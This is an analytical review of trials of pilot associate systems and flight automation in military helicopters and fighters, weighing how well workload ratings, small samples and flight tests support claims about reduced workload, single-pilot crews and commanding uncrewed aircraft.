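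The crews tolerated the mistakes fairly well. They reported correcting the display functions between "seldom" and "now and then", and found the software's behaviour almost always predictable. The small panel that showed the inferred tasks scored between 4.0 and 4.4 for usefulness, where 4 meant "of considerable use", although some pilots complained of too little training with it.

Before the tests, Boeing set an average score of 3.5 as the minimum for a satisfactory display function, and three of the four functions reached it. In the full missions, all eight pilots left every function on, although they were free to switch any of them off. Miller interprets this as a sign of trust. It is some evidence of trust, but the functions were on by default and the pilots were in a simulator to evaluate them, so switching one off would have been slightly odd.

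### What the 11 points can be credited to

The simulation left out automatic task allocation and estimated intent only for actions on contact. The lower workload is therefore mainly evidence that managing displays and supplying the planners' recommendations helps the crew. It provides almost no evidence that an associate reduces workload by taking over tasks from the crew, which is the more ambitious part of the idea.

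The result also does not show how much each of the working functions contributed, because switching off the associate removed the data fusion, assessment software and planners as well as the display management. A good route suggestion may have saved more work than all the automatic page changes, or less. Miller acknowledges that the whole benefit cannot be attributed to the interface.

The baseline cockpit also had the advanced equipment, which was a sound choice because better sensors could otherwise have explained the result. But that equipment gave the crews more information to handle, and the designers had built the associate to handle it. Some of the 11-point difference may therefore come from the associate relieving crews of work that the new equipment had created. Comparing the complete cockpit with an ordinary Apache would instead test whether a squadron would be better off with the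 whole package.

A simpler aid might also have done nearly as well. The pilot would have to press a button to call up a preset group of pages for "contact" or "attack", but the displays would never change unexpectedly. The simulation compared automatic page selection with manual selection and did not test this option.

### The performance data and the flight tests

When Miller reported the ratings, Boeing was still analysing the objective performance data, which he promised for a later paper. The most likely place to find them is Benes and Robertson's conference paper, *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Test Approach and Results for Boeing Simulation*. Boeing's Greta Robertson then covered the flights in *Flight Demonstration of an Associate System*, which she presented at the American Helicopter Society's annual forum in May 2000.

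The society's successor sells both papers, and neither the objective simulator results nor the flight-test results appear to be freely available. The same is true of an earlier assessment of the programme, Esquibel, Swinsick and Arthur's *A Mid-Point Evaluation Of The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate*. The public record is surprisingly thin for the Army's largest research programme of its time. It shows that the helicopter flew more than 91 sorties, but not whether crews with the associate found more targets, were shot at less or finished their missions sooner.

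### Asking about one intervention at a time

Brand and Schulte tested the Munich associate with military helicopter pilots, who flew realistic missions in a simulator while directing uncrewed aircraft. The researchers then reviewed 45 of the associate's interventions with the crews. They do not state how many pilots took part.

| Pilots' judgement of the intervention | Share of the 45 |
|---|---|
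| The type of help suited the situation | 93% |
| It was useful | 87% |
| It put them under no time pressure | 87% |
| They felt supported | 84% |
| They clearly understood which type of help it was | 78% |
| The timing was appropriate | 78% |
| They had enough time to solve the problem | 67% |
| It did not help enough | 14% |
| It took away too much work | 11% |

Asking pilots about individual interventions shows which parts of the help went wrong, unlike a workload score for a whole flight. Here, the weakest points were timing and clarity. In about ten of the 45 cases, the pilot did not clearly understand whether the software was drawing his attention to a task, simplifying it or taking it over. Pilots found about 39 interventions (87%) useful but clearly understood only about 35 (78%), so they must have found at least four useful without clearly understanding them. The pilot whose after-take-off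 checklist the software completed also rated clarity lowest, giving it 5 out of 7 and everything else 6.

A pilot can welcome help he does not fully understand, especially if it has just kept him from crashing. But afterwards he has to work out which tasks are his and which are the system's, and asking him whether the help was useful does not measure that extra work.

If the 45 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a result of 87% would run from about 74% to 94%. They were not independent, because a few pilots supplied all of them and one easily pleased pilot could account for several. The associate also intervened in 37 types of task during the trial, so 45 cases are too few to show whether its help was reliable for any particular type.

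The trial's main limitation is that nobody flew without the associate, so it could not show whether the associate reduced workload. Brand and Schulte chose an exploratory trial, without hypotheses or alternative versions of the system, because their missions were too complex to repeat exactly and suitable pilots were scarce. This was a reasonable way to learn how the associate behaved.

This also affects the most dramatic result. Brand and Schulte report that the associate prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown or by replanning the route shortly before a threat was detected. Those actions plainly mattered in the simulator. But some crews might have caught the mistake themselves in the last few seconds, and others may have made it only because they were directing uncrewed aircraft or expected the software to watch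 over them. Only flights without the associate could show how often crews forget the landing gear.

Another limitation of the 45 cases is that they include only occasions when the software acted. If it failed to act while a pilot struggled, that failure would not be in the sample.

### CAMA in the simulator and in the air

The same university had run a similar trial two decades earlier. In November 1997 and May 1998, ten German Air Force transport pilots each flew a simulated mission three times with CAMA. The mission ran from take-off through a low-level drop among surface-to-air missile sites to the return flight. To keep the workload realistic, the researchers added bad weather, crossing traffic, new missile sites and a change of destination.

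The pilots needed little time to get used to CAMA. They rated it from 1 (best) to 7 on questions such as whether they understood its actions, whether it made them aware of their own mistakes, and whether it was restrained or pushy. According to Lenz and Onken, the pilots thought it improved flight safety, mission efficiency and the chance of survival.

A questionnaire is an odd way to establish the last of these. A simulator with missile sites can record how long each aircraft stays within their range and how often it is hit. Comparing those records with flights without CAMA would have given much stronger evidence than the pilots' opinion, but Lenz and Onken describe no such flights. They mention a separate analysis that used eye tracking and recorded data, which could at least show where pilots had trouble with the displays.

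By the third run, each pilot had also practiced the mission, so an improvement between runs could come from learning the system, the mission, or both.

In March 2000, experienced military transport pilots flew with CAMA on a German research aircraft, on instrument and low-level segments. Lenz and Onken call the flights successful and say the researchers recorded sensor inputs and the system's internal states so they could replay the flights in the simulator. Lenz and Onken give no workload or performance figures, so the flights showed that the software could run on live aircraft data, but not how it affected the crew.

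### The Air Force and Stanford trial

The most promising recent trial design is the one used for a tablet-based aid from Stanford University that searches manuals during an emergency. The aid covers one kind of task and the pilot consults it when he has a problem, so it is not an associate. But 24 pilots at the US Air Force Test Pilot School tried it in the air, in a Learjet 25. They flew two specially designed scenarios, once without the aid and once with it (Beach, 2026, *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*). The team wanted to measure its effect on workload, decision-making and the ability to diagnose confusing system failures.

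Having each pilot fly both ways removes differences between pilots from the comparison, and 24 pilots is a large sample for this field. If they filled in the TLX and their answers varied as much as those in Boeing's simulation, the margin of error would be about 4 points instead of 8. However, a pilot who has already diagnosed a fault knows the answer, so he needs a different one for the second flight. The two faults must then be equally hard, or the team must swap them between pilots. Beach does not explain how the team handled this.

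In January 2026, the researchers were still analysing the results and planned to publish them in a paper, but they appear to have published none by October. One test pilot said that the flights had helped him see which information pilots trusted and "what follow-up questions they asked under pressure". Those questions matter for workload because a search that takes a few seconds saves little effort if the pilot then needs to ask three more questions to get a usable answer.

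A different assistant has flown on operational aircraft. Anews' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026) reports that Murdock, a portable system from Beacon AI, logged 20 hours on five flights aboard Air Force KC-46A tankers in August and September 2026. It reads data from the aircraft and advises the crew but controls nothing. The company called this a significant step towards deployment, but it announced only hours and flights, much as Boeing gave a count of sorties in 1999.

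### Small samples, training and developers as testers

| Trial | Pilots | Comparison | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, simulator, 1998 | 8 | Same equipment without the associate | Workload 46 against 57 |
| CAMA, simulator, 1997–98 | 10 | None | Favourable ratings |
| CAMA, research aircraft, 2000 | Not stated | None | Software worked in flight |
| Munich helicopter associate, simulator | Not stated | None | 87% of 45 interventions useful |
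| Air Force and Stanford, Learjet 25 | 24 | Same pilots without the assistant | Not yet published |

The samples are small because a trial of this kind needs military pilots and takes them away from their units for days or weeks. Some recent work uses even fewer pilots. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian fighter pilots rated 15 written answers to five tactical questions. They considered most of the answers adequate, but sitting at a desk and reading an answer about formation flying is a poor test of using the software in a cockpit.

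Brief training can make a good associate look worse than it is, because pilots spend effort working out what the system is doing. It can also make an associate look better than it is, because the system is still new and interesting and pilots may not yet have met its worst mistakes. Boeing's pilots had almost 25 hours of preparation, which is generous for an experiment but far less than the hundreds of hours a squadron pilot would spend with the system. None of these trials tested whether pilots came to check the software less over months of use.

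In every completed trial in the table, people who had built the system also helped test it, because nobody else knew how to run the software. But developers choose missions that exercise what they have built, and they can unintentionally teach pilots to avoid its weak spots. Pilots may also give generous ratings out of politeness to the engineers who ask for them, and they always know whether the associate is on. Boeing set its pass mark in advance, which gave some protection against a generous reading of the results. Stanford's developers ran their own simulator tests, but students at the Test Pilot School worked on the flight tests as part of their course, which adds at least some outside judgement.

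### Felt workload and mission performance

Lower workload is useful in itself, because a pilot with spare capacity can deal with the next surprise, but it does not necessarily mean a better mission. If a trial measured only workload, a copilot would score better by sending the software's reports unchecked, and Rauffet's drone operators would show no benefit, even though they detected more vehicles with the same workload.

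One reason trials rely on ratings is that mission outcomes take a great many flights to measure. Suppose an associate halves the chance of losing the helicopter on a mission from 20% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, a trial needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

missions in each condition, where p₁ and p₂ are the two loss rates. With 0.2 and 0.1, that is 196 missions with the associate and 196 without. Boeing's crews flew eight of each. Even a very valuable associate could easily have shown no measurable effect on losses.

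Harder scenarios reduce the number of flights needed. If crews without help would crash in 80% of cases and help cut this to 40%, the same formula gives about 20 flights in each condition. Arnold, Robertson and colleagues took this approach in *A Pilot Study*, putting 23 pilots into simulated versions of real fatal accidents. They found that a simple assistant that gave advice sparingly, without waiting for a question, improved safety dramatically. But a naive version could increase the number of fatal accidents, because its language model sometimes produced false information. A questionnaire might well have missed that difference, since a confident wrong answer can seem just as helpful as a right one at the time.

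Results from such scenarios apply to emergencies. A trial also needs to include some of the hundreds of ordinary flights on which an assistant has nothing useful to add and can only interrupt.

Trials can also test whether the software's judgement matters by comparing it with random behaviour. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant that changed its visual, spoken and written guidance according to measurements of the pilot's brain activity. Eight licensed pilots prepared a virtual aircraft for flight with this assistant, with a paper checklist, and with a version that changed its guidance at random. If the random version had helped as much, the brain measurements would have added nothing. The paper describes its results as "indicative trends rather than definitive proofs" because it had so few pilots, but larger trials could easily include a random condition.

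Roth and colleagues recommend testing in realistic scenarios that include demanding and unusual cases. They recommend measuring the outcome and how the crew reached it, and collecting the pilots' own assessments and physiological readings. A trial of an associate that proposes a new route could record whether the helicopter stayed out of missile range, how long the crew took to decide, how much of that time they spent looking at the proposal, and how hard the work felt. Decision times vary continuously and can be recorded many times in a flight, so a trial needs far fewer missions to compare them than to compare crash rates.

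The unusual cases should include failures of the associate itself. The published accounts of these trials describe mistakes the software happened to make, such as Boeing's false contacts, but no test in which the testers deliberately made it follow the wrong plan or stop working at a bad moment. Such a test would measure the extra work of noticing the failure and taking the tasks back, which pilots can only guess at in a questionnaire after a flight where nothing went wrong.

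## Automation that flies the aircraft while the pilot supervises

In most trials of associate systems, the pilots flew the aircraft and the software helped with related tasks. Since 2014, DARPA and later the US Army have developed automation that flies the aircraft itself. The pilot states a goal, such as a landing site, and the software plans the route, flies it and lands while the pilot supervises.

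An associate has to infer the crew's goal. When a crew meets a threat, for example, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate must work out whether they mean to slip past it or attack. Automation that follows stated goals doesn't have to infer them, but the pilot has to enter the goal and update it whenever it changes. If headquarters radios a new landing site and the pilot is too busy to update the software, the helicopter will fly to the old one.

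### Two ways to build a mechanical copilot

DARPA's Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) programme aimed to build a removable kit that could fly an existing aircraft from takeoff to landing and handle emergencies on the way. At the launch, programme manager Daniel Patt told industry that ALIAS could turn the pilot from a systems operator into a "mission supervisor", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

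Aurora Flight Sciences built a robot that took the copilot's place. Lowy (2016), in *That pilot in the cockpit may someday be a robot*, describes it flying a Cessna Caravan from the right-hand seat in October 2016. Cameras read the gauges and switches, and the software used the readings to maintain a model of the aircraft's state, according to Aviation Week. Actuators moved the control column and pedals, and an arm worked the throttle. The pilot in the left seat could use a tablet to order a new height, speed or heading, or to programme a whole flight. Smithsonian Magazine's *Siri, Land the Plane* adds that the system took voice commands and could help complete checklists.

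Because the robot used the same controls as a human, it could in principle fly aircraft from the 1950s that have no electronic controls. Aurora's chief executive claimed that it could do everything a human could except look out of the window, but helicopter pilots rely heavily on looking outside when flying low.

Sikorsky, the Lockheed Martin company that makes the Black Hawk, connected its MATRIX system to the flight controls instead. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces or rotor blades. MATRIX can send its own commands by the same route, so nothing has to grip the stick. According to Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Demonstrate Future Battlefield Logistics Missions with Autonomous Utility Helicopter*, MATRIX builds a flight plan from goals such as the destination. AIN (2017) reported that Sikorsky had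 tried the system on an S-76 helicopter and a Caravan by March 2017, when the company moved into the programme's third phase.

MATRIX does not learn as it flies. Breaking Defense's *DARPA, Army Test Optionally Manned Helicopter (It's Not A.I.)* (2018) reports that Sikorsky chose software that always produces the same output from the same input, so that it could go through safety certification.

### Giving orders and taking control back

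A pilot flies a conventional helicopter with both hands and both feet. With MATRIX, he can tap a tablet to order a takeoff, a route or a landing in a certain area. For finer control, he uses a joystick-like inceptor to indicate the movement he wants, and the computer works out the adjustments.

A loadmaster on the ground can also direct the helicopter from a tablet while picking up cargo or casualties. The computer mediates between his instructions and those of the pilot on board. The pilot doesn't have to relay every small correction, but he has to know what the loadmaster has ordered, or the helicopter's movements will surprise him.

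The pilot can change a flight without switching the automation off. Lieutenant Colonel Carl Ott, the Army test pilot who flew the system in 2018, said a pilot could "re-suggest, re-route or re-plan on the fly". In a later demonstration for the US Marine Corps, military pilots in a simulator changed the flight path by hand to see how well MATRIX replanned in response, according to Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating MATRIX Flight Autonomy to the U.S. Marine Corps*. Crews can hand over more or fewer tasks from moment to moment, which is convenient but gives them more chances to lose track of who is doing what.

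Breaking Defense reports that MATRIX keeps checking on the crew even when they take full manual control, and can take over if they are about to crash. It would override the pilots, as Auto GCAS does in a fighter, but it would have to detect an imminent crash in an aircraft that routinely flies among trees and wires. Sikorsky would also have to decide whether a pilot could cancel the takeover.

### From the first Army pilots to the H-60Mx

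Army pilots first flew with MATRIX in October 2018, in a modified S-76B at Fort Eustis, Virginia. One of them, Ott, had first used the tablet three days earlier, according to DARPA (2018). Over about an hour, he used the system to fly at low level, land in confined spaces and avoid wires, and the helicopter adjusted one landing to miss a vehicle. Sikorsky said that someone who was not a pilot had operated the aircraft for almost an hour after 45 minutes of training. These flights showed how quickly people could learn to give the system orders, but because test pilots were aboard for safety, the flights did not show whether a newcomer could cope if the software failed.

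On 5 February 2022, a Black Hawk flew for 30 minutes over Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody on board, and it made a shorter flight two days later. Defense News' *For the first time, Black Hawk helicopter flies without anyone aboard* (2022) describes a cockpit switch for setting the number of pilots present, which the team set to zero for the first time. The helicopter did its own pre-flight checks, took off, steered around a Manhattan skyline simulated in the sensor data fed to its software, and landed. DARPA and Sikorsky had by then spent about $160 million, split roughly equally.

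The flight was good evidence that the software could fly a simple mission. Because there was no pilot, the flight could not show how much work the software saves one.

In a 2025 exercise, a National Guard soldier became the first to command an autonomous Black Hawk with a tablet. Soldiers attached a 2,900-pound water tank while the helicopter hovered steadily above them. AVweb's *U.S. Soldier First to Command Autonomous Black Hawk* also describes a load of rocket launch tubes and a simulated patient transfer to a piloted helicopter. These jobs were more realistic than flying through an imaginary city, but they were done without enemy opposition.

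That same year, the Army and Sikorsky fitted fly-by-wire controls and MATRIX to an experimental Black Hawk, the H-60Mx. The Army announced its delivery in March 2026. According to the Army's release on DVIDS (2026), test pilots would examine how well people could control the helicopter from the ground and how it performed on its own in complex missions. DARPA (2026) said the next phase would explore flight with a reduced crew.

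In May 2026, *Enabling Autonomy* (Arterburn, Polycarpe and Ott, 2026) mentioned development work on the aircraft, but neither the Army nor Sikorsky appears to have published results from those tests by late November. Flights at Tullahoma, Tennessee, on 19 November involved a different aircraft, Near Earth Autonomy's RUC-60, an older Black Hawk that the company and its partners are converting to carry up to 8,000 pounds of cargo under a separate Army initiative. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the RUC-60 followed the terrain at 300 feet and obeyed hold orders from operators more than 45 nautical miles away.

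The H-60Mx is the main testbed for the Army's Strategic Autonomy Flight Enabler (SAFE) programme. SAFE is meant to produce one autonomy kit that the Army can install across its hundreds of Black Hawks and build into later aircraft. One of these is the MV-75, a Bell tiltrotor that the Army plans to give to a first unit in fiscal year 2030. It will need less conversion because it will have fly-by-wire controls from the start.

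However, MATRIX may never fly in the MV-75. Defense Daily's *Army's Work With H-60Mx Black Hawk To Inform Bringing Autonomy To MV-75* reports that Sikorsky's Rich Benton said the Army was using the Black Hawk to reduce the risks for the MV-75, but he would not say which technology the Army would transfer. Bell flew its own demonstrator autonomously in December 2019. *Autonomy Demos and the Evolution of Optimally Crewed Vehicles* (Lusardi, Christensen and Govers, 2024) describes Bell's work on a digital copilot that helps when the crew asks and can warn them or move the controls when safety requires it.

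### Workload claims and workload measurements

The Army claims in its release that the system "dramatically reduces pilot workload" but gives no figures. DARPA and Sikorsky have made similar claims since at least 2018. The claim is plausible, because holding a hover in gusty wind takes most of a pilot's attention and MATRIX can do it for him. But there seems to be no published comparison of pilots' workload with and without MATRIX.

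The closest published measurement covers only one part of this automation, the flight control system. *Effects of Control System Augmentation Level on Pilot Workload and Effectiveness* (Berger, Mansur and colleagues, 2024) compared fly-by-wire controls with the kind in older Army helicopters. The stabilising software in the older kind can use only a small part of the controls' range, often about 10%, whereas fly-by-wire software can use all of it and so can hold height, speed and position much more firmly.

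Six Army pilots flew two ten-minute scouting missions in a NASA simulator, each flying alone and trying to stay below 150 feet. Every 30 seconds they rated their workload by pressing one of five buttons. If a pilot failed to answer within 15 seconds, the researchers assumed he was too busy and recorded a 5. These were the averages for the first mission, along a river valley:

| | Older controls | Fly-by-wire |
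|---|---|---|
| Workload during the flight (1 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.09 |
| Workload rated afterwards (1 to 3) | 2.11 | 1.77 |
| Time above 150 feet | 7.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Time hovering | 62 s | 45 s |

Workload during the flight fell by only 0.21 points, about a third of the standard deviation of the ratings. Performance improved more. In the second mission, the pilots had to stay within 5 knots of a set speed and strayed outside that range for about 7 seconds with fly-by-wire, compared with 37 seconds with the older controls. They may have used some of the effort they saved to fly more precisely, which would be a benefit that workload ratings don't measure.

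All the pilots flew the fly-by-wire version first, so practice should have helped them with the older controls, and the true difference may be larger than measured. But three of the six compared two different helicopter designs, so some of the difference may not be due to the controls.

The brain recordings were also inconsistent. They suggested less mental engagement with fly-by-wire in the first mission but more in the second, although the pilots reported less workload in both. Berger and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar control response or the effort of flying more accurately could explain this. A companion study, *Real-Time Neurophysiological and Subjective Indices of Cognitive Engagement in High-Speed Flight* (D'Alessandro, Mackie and colleagues, 2024), found that a pilot's own ratings were more consistent over repeated flights than his brain readings.

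In all these flights, the pilot was still steering. An experiment by Whalley, Goerzen and colleagues (2016), reported in *Flight Test Results for a New Mission-Adaptive Autonomy System*, is a better model for testing MATRIX. They flew a real Black Hawk with no autonomous features, with software that only displayed guidance, and with full autonomy. Comparing the three separates the work of finding a route from the work of flying it. If displayed guidance alone gave most of the benefit, a crew could get that benefit without leaving the controls to a machine.

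### Learned agents in fighters

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme used software that had learned air combat by trial and error in simulation. In August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, but the agent had perfect information about his position, which no real sensor provides.

The programme then moved to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 rebuilt so that experimental software can fly it. Machine-learning agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 one flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Two people on board could switch the agent off. DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights, but it did not disclose who won.

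Earlier in ACE, researchers tried to measure whether pilots trusted such an agent, using a method DARPA described in 2021. A pilot sat in the back of an L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa and managed a wider battle on a display while the aircraft manoeuvred. A second pilot, in front, moved the controls as the agent directed, so it appeared to the first pilot that the agent was flying. Sensors recorded the first pilot's physical responses, and the researchers compared how long he spent on the battle with how long he spent looking outside to check on the aircraft.

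Measuring how much the pilot checks the agent is more useful than asking whether he trusts it, because checking is part of his workload. But a glance outside can also be ordinary good airmanship, and the pilot knew that a human in front could stop a dangerous manoeuvre. Less checking is an improvement only if the agent deserves the trust. DARPA's description included no results.

Trust may also be short-lived when the software keeps changing. The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so a pilot who had learned how an agent behaved on one flight could find it behaving differently on the next.

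In Europe's best-known test, Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, flew a Saab Gripen E three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. It practised long-range combat, in which pilots fight with radar and missiles without seeing each other. On the third flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D. The Gripen E has one seat, so only the pilot who handed over control could take it back.

| | Manoeuvre | Weapons | Takeover |
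|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawk with MATRIX and a crew | Software, towards the pilot's goal | None involved | Pilot can take control; software can step in before a crash |
| X-62A | Agent | Simulated | People on board could switch the agent off |
| Gripen E with Centaur | Agent, after the pilot hands over | Agent told the pilot when to fire | Pilot |

Centaur left firing to the pilot, but it chose the position and the moment before prompting him. To judge the shot, he had to understand a fight he had not been flying. If he simply obeyed the prompt, he would save work but would not use his own judgement. Saab and Helsing's announcement included no workload measurement, so it is unknown how much checking the pilot did.

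### Spending the saving on a smaller crew

DARPA's 2018 list of ALIAS features included support for "reduced workload and/or reduced crew". These aims conflict, because removing one pilot gives the remaining one more to do. Aurora's demonstrations were openly about replacing the second pilot, partly because of a pilot shortage. AVweb's *Army Receives First Optionally Piloted Black Hawk* links the H-60Mx to an Army plan to cut traditional aviation posts.

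Suppose two pilots share W units of work equally and each spends a further c units coordinating with the other. Automation removes h units of the work but adds s units of supervision. A single pilot with automation is no busier than each pilot was before only if

W − h + s ≤ W/2 + c.

With invented numbers, let W be 12, c 1, h 6 and s 1. Each pilot's workload is then as follows:

| | Automation working | Automation failed |
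|---|---|---|
| Two pilots | 4.5 | 7 |
| One pilot | 7 | 12 |

Without automation, two pilots would each have a workload of 7. With it, the Army can either reduce each pilot's workload to 4.5 or remove one pilot and leave the other at 7. On an ordinary day, the single pilot appears as comfortable as the original two. But removing a pilot uses up the whole reduction in workload from automation, and a failure raises the remaining pilot's workload to 12, before counting the work of finding out what went wrong.

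A lone pilot would probably not lose all the automation at once. In a well-designed fly-by-wire helicopter, the basic controls could still hold height and speed if the mission software failed. But he would have to fly, find his position, talk on the radio and diagnose the fault by himself, perhaps under fire, after a long period of supervising. With two pilots, one can fly while the other does the rest.

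Besides handling the controls, a second pilot may see a wire on his side, remember an instruction the other pilot missed, or ask why they are flying into a particular valley. MATRIX can avoid the wire if its sensors detect it, but it takes the destination from the pilot and does not evaluate it. An associate with a model of the mission might. The two could work together, with MATRIX flying the aircraft and the associate checking whether the goal still makes sense, although a single fault in the map data could still cause errors in both.

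Automation might do better than a human copilot if a single hit wounded everyone in the cockpit, because it would keep flying even if both pilots were unconscious. The War Zone's *Army Chopper Pilots Fly With Digital Co-Pilot That Could Revolutionize Flight* suggests that ALIAS could react at once if the crew were incapacitated.

The Air Line Pilots Association, quoted by Lowy, points to the Qantas airliner whose engine exploded in 2010 with about 450 people on board. Fragments damaged several other systems, and warning messages arrived faster than the crew could deal with them. Five experienced pilots, three of them captains, happened to be aboard, and together they landed the aircraft. The association has an interest in keeping pilots employed, and a crew of five is weak evidence about the difference between two pilots and one. But the case does show that when many systems fail, a crew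 may not have enough attention to deal with the failures, even with someone free to fly the aircraft.

Bailey, Kramer and colleagues (2017), in *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations*, compared crew sizes in a NASA airliner simulator. Workload was significantly higher with one pilot than with two, and pilots rated safety and performance as worse. All crews, including the single pilots, coped with the failures. The simulator had an ordinary cockpit without a system like MATRIX, so better automation could narrow the gap. Military pilots also have tasks that airline pilots don't, such as using terrain for cover and watching for missiles.

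Berger's pilots managed their scouting missions alone, but only for ten minutes at a time, in daylight, with a reduced set of duties. In 2018, Breaking Defense expected combat flights to carry at least one pilot and often two, while the software might fly alone on low-risk missions, such as supply runs through friendly airspace. A failure on such a supply run would not endanger or overload a crew. A single pilot in combat is the hardest case to justify, because he has the most to do if the software fails and nobody to share the work.

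## Commanding uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit

Giving a crew more aircraft to command adds to their workload, just as removing one of two pilots adds to the other's. Crewed-uncrewed teaming, which armed forces usually call manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T), means operating uncrewed aircraft together with a crewed one, often under command from its cockpit. A helicopter crew can send an uncrewed aircraft over the next ridge to see what is there before they cross it themselves, but someone in the helicopter has to direct that aircraft and look at what it finds.

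In the two-seat transport helicopter that Brand and Schulte studied, the commander directs the uncrewed aircraft. He becomes a "mission manager" who must follow events in several distant places at once. He may be looking at a bridge 15 kilometres ahead through one aircraft's camera and at a landing site through another's, and not notice a village his own helicopter is passing. The pilot flying takes over much of the commander's work on the helicopter and has less help watching for wires.

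### Steering, waypoints and tasks

The commander can direct an uncrewed aircraft in three ways. He can steer it himself. He can place waypoints on a map and let an autopilot fly between them. Or he can give it a task, such as "reconnoitre this route", and let software on the aircraft choose the path and point the camera.

Here is how ten minutes of scouting might go with one aircraft. All the numbers are invented.

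| Time | Steering | Waypoints | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Begins steering, one correction every 5 s | Enters 8 points | Gives one order |
| 3 min | Examines a possible vehicle | Examines it | Examines it |
| 6 min | Steers round a newly detected radar | Moves 4 points | Approves a detour |
| 8 min | Examines a second object | Examines it | Examines it |
| Throughout | Watches constantly | Checks progress every minute | Checks progress every 2 minutes |

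Suppose a steering correction takes 3 seconds, a waypoint 4, an order or approval 6, a progress check 5, and examining an object 20. The next table gives the commands, the checks (including objects examined) and the commander's total time in seconds.

| | One aircraft | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 120 / 2 / 400 s | 240 / 4 / 800 s | 360 / 6 / 1,200 s | 480 / 8 / 1,600 s |
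| Waypoints | 12 / 12 / 138 s | 24 / 24 / 276 s | 36 / 36 / 414 s | 48 / 48 / 552 s |
| Task | 2 / 7 / 77 s | 4 / 14 / 154 s | 6 / 21 / 231 s | 8 / 28 / 308 s |

If the helicopter's own mission takes half the commander's time, he has 300 seconds left. He cannot steer even one uncrewed aircraft in that time, but he can manage two by setting waypoints or three by assigning tasks.

With task-based guidance, commands take only 12 of the 77 seconds per aircraft. Even if giving orders took no time, the commander could manage four aircraft but not five, because he would still have to check their progress and examine what they found. He could save more time only by checking less, which is safe only if the software rarely makes mistakes.

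The table also leaves out the time he loses when switching between aircraft. If he needs 4 seconds before each check to remember where that aircraft is and what it was doing, three aircraft take 315 seconds, which is more time than he has. The average also doesn't show peaks in workload, such as when one enemy radar forces all three aircraft to detour at the same moment.

Planners can give an uncrewed aircraft some of its orders before take-off. Ceder (2026), in *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*, describes a September test in which US Navy planners sent an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone, a complete plan of what to do and when. The programme's manager said this could reduce the burden on operators. It probably would while the plan worked, but somebody would have to change the plan when it failed, and the crew is likely to be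 busiest then.

### Agents on the aircraft, an associate in the cockpit

Brand and Schulte's design uses two kinds of software. An agent aboard each uncrewed aircraft is the crew's subordinate, which accepts a task from them and works out how to do it. The associate in the helicopter works alongside the crew, comparing what they are doing with what the mission requires. It can guide their attention, simplify a task or, as a last resort, take one over.

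The forgotten reconnaissance task shows why the agents alone are not enough. No agent had malfunctioned when the commander forgot to have the helicopter's next leg scouted. Software that only carries out orders treats an aircraft without a task as available. The associate had the plan for the whole mission, so it could supply the missing task, and after that the scouting was an ordinary job for a subordinate agent.

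If the agents had the same freedom as the associate, three agents that each detected the gap might all leave their own tasks to fill it, and the commander would have to keep track of three machines' decisions. Agents do need some initiative within a task, for example to fly round a radar on the way, but a crew can follow events more easily if only the associate takes the initiative in deciding which tasks the mission needs.

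An associate with an outdated plan can also add work here. If the commander had deliberately left the leg unscouted because headquarters had just radioed a new destination, he would have had to work out why an aircraft had moved and call it back. Because both the commander and the associate can give orders, the display needs to show who gave the current one.

### How many aircraft one person can manage

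The best-known experiments on how many uncrewed aircraft one person can control put people at consoles, with no aircraft of their own to fly. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots control one or two simulated uncrewed aircraft. An autopilot improved the pilots' navigation and also their search for targets, presumably because it freed attention for the camera.

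Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper (2002) had twelve people control one, two or four uncrewed aircraft. Software that asked for consent before acting had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and software that acted unless the person vetoed it. Giving the machine more authority therefore did not necessarily help people control more aircraft well.

Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot, and Stephanie Guerlain found a much higher limit in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They had 42 Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, and the operators mainly had to match them to new targets. With 16 missiles, the operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance, and their situation awareness was also significantly worse. Cummings and Guerlain also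 suggested that performance starts to decline when a person is busy more than 70% of the time.

That threshold matters a great deal for someone who already has another job. Let T be the length of the period, w the time his own aircraft takes and k the time each uncrewed aircraft takes. He can then manage at most

N = (0.7T − w) / k

uncrewed aircraft. For the helicopter commander with task-based guidance, this gives (420 − 300) / 77, or about 1.6, so he should direct one aircraft instead of three. An operator with the same software and nothing else to do could manage five.

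**Helicopters.** Commanders in the Munich simulator directed three reconnaissance aircraft with task-based guidance. Brand and Schulte cite earlier experiments from their institute as evidence that guiding several aircraft from the cockpit is "basically possible". Their own trial offers limited support, because crews flew whole missions this way and rated most of the associate's help as useful. But no crew flew with one aircraft or none for comparison, so the trial did not measure how much workload each additional aircraft adds. The missions were also designed to be unusually stressful, so the forgotten task is poor evidence of how often an ordinary crew would forget one.

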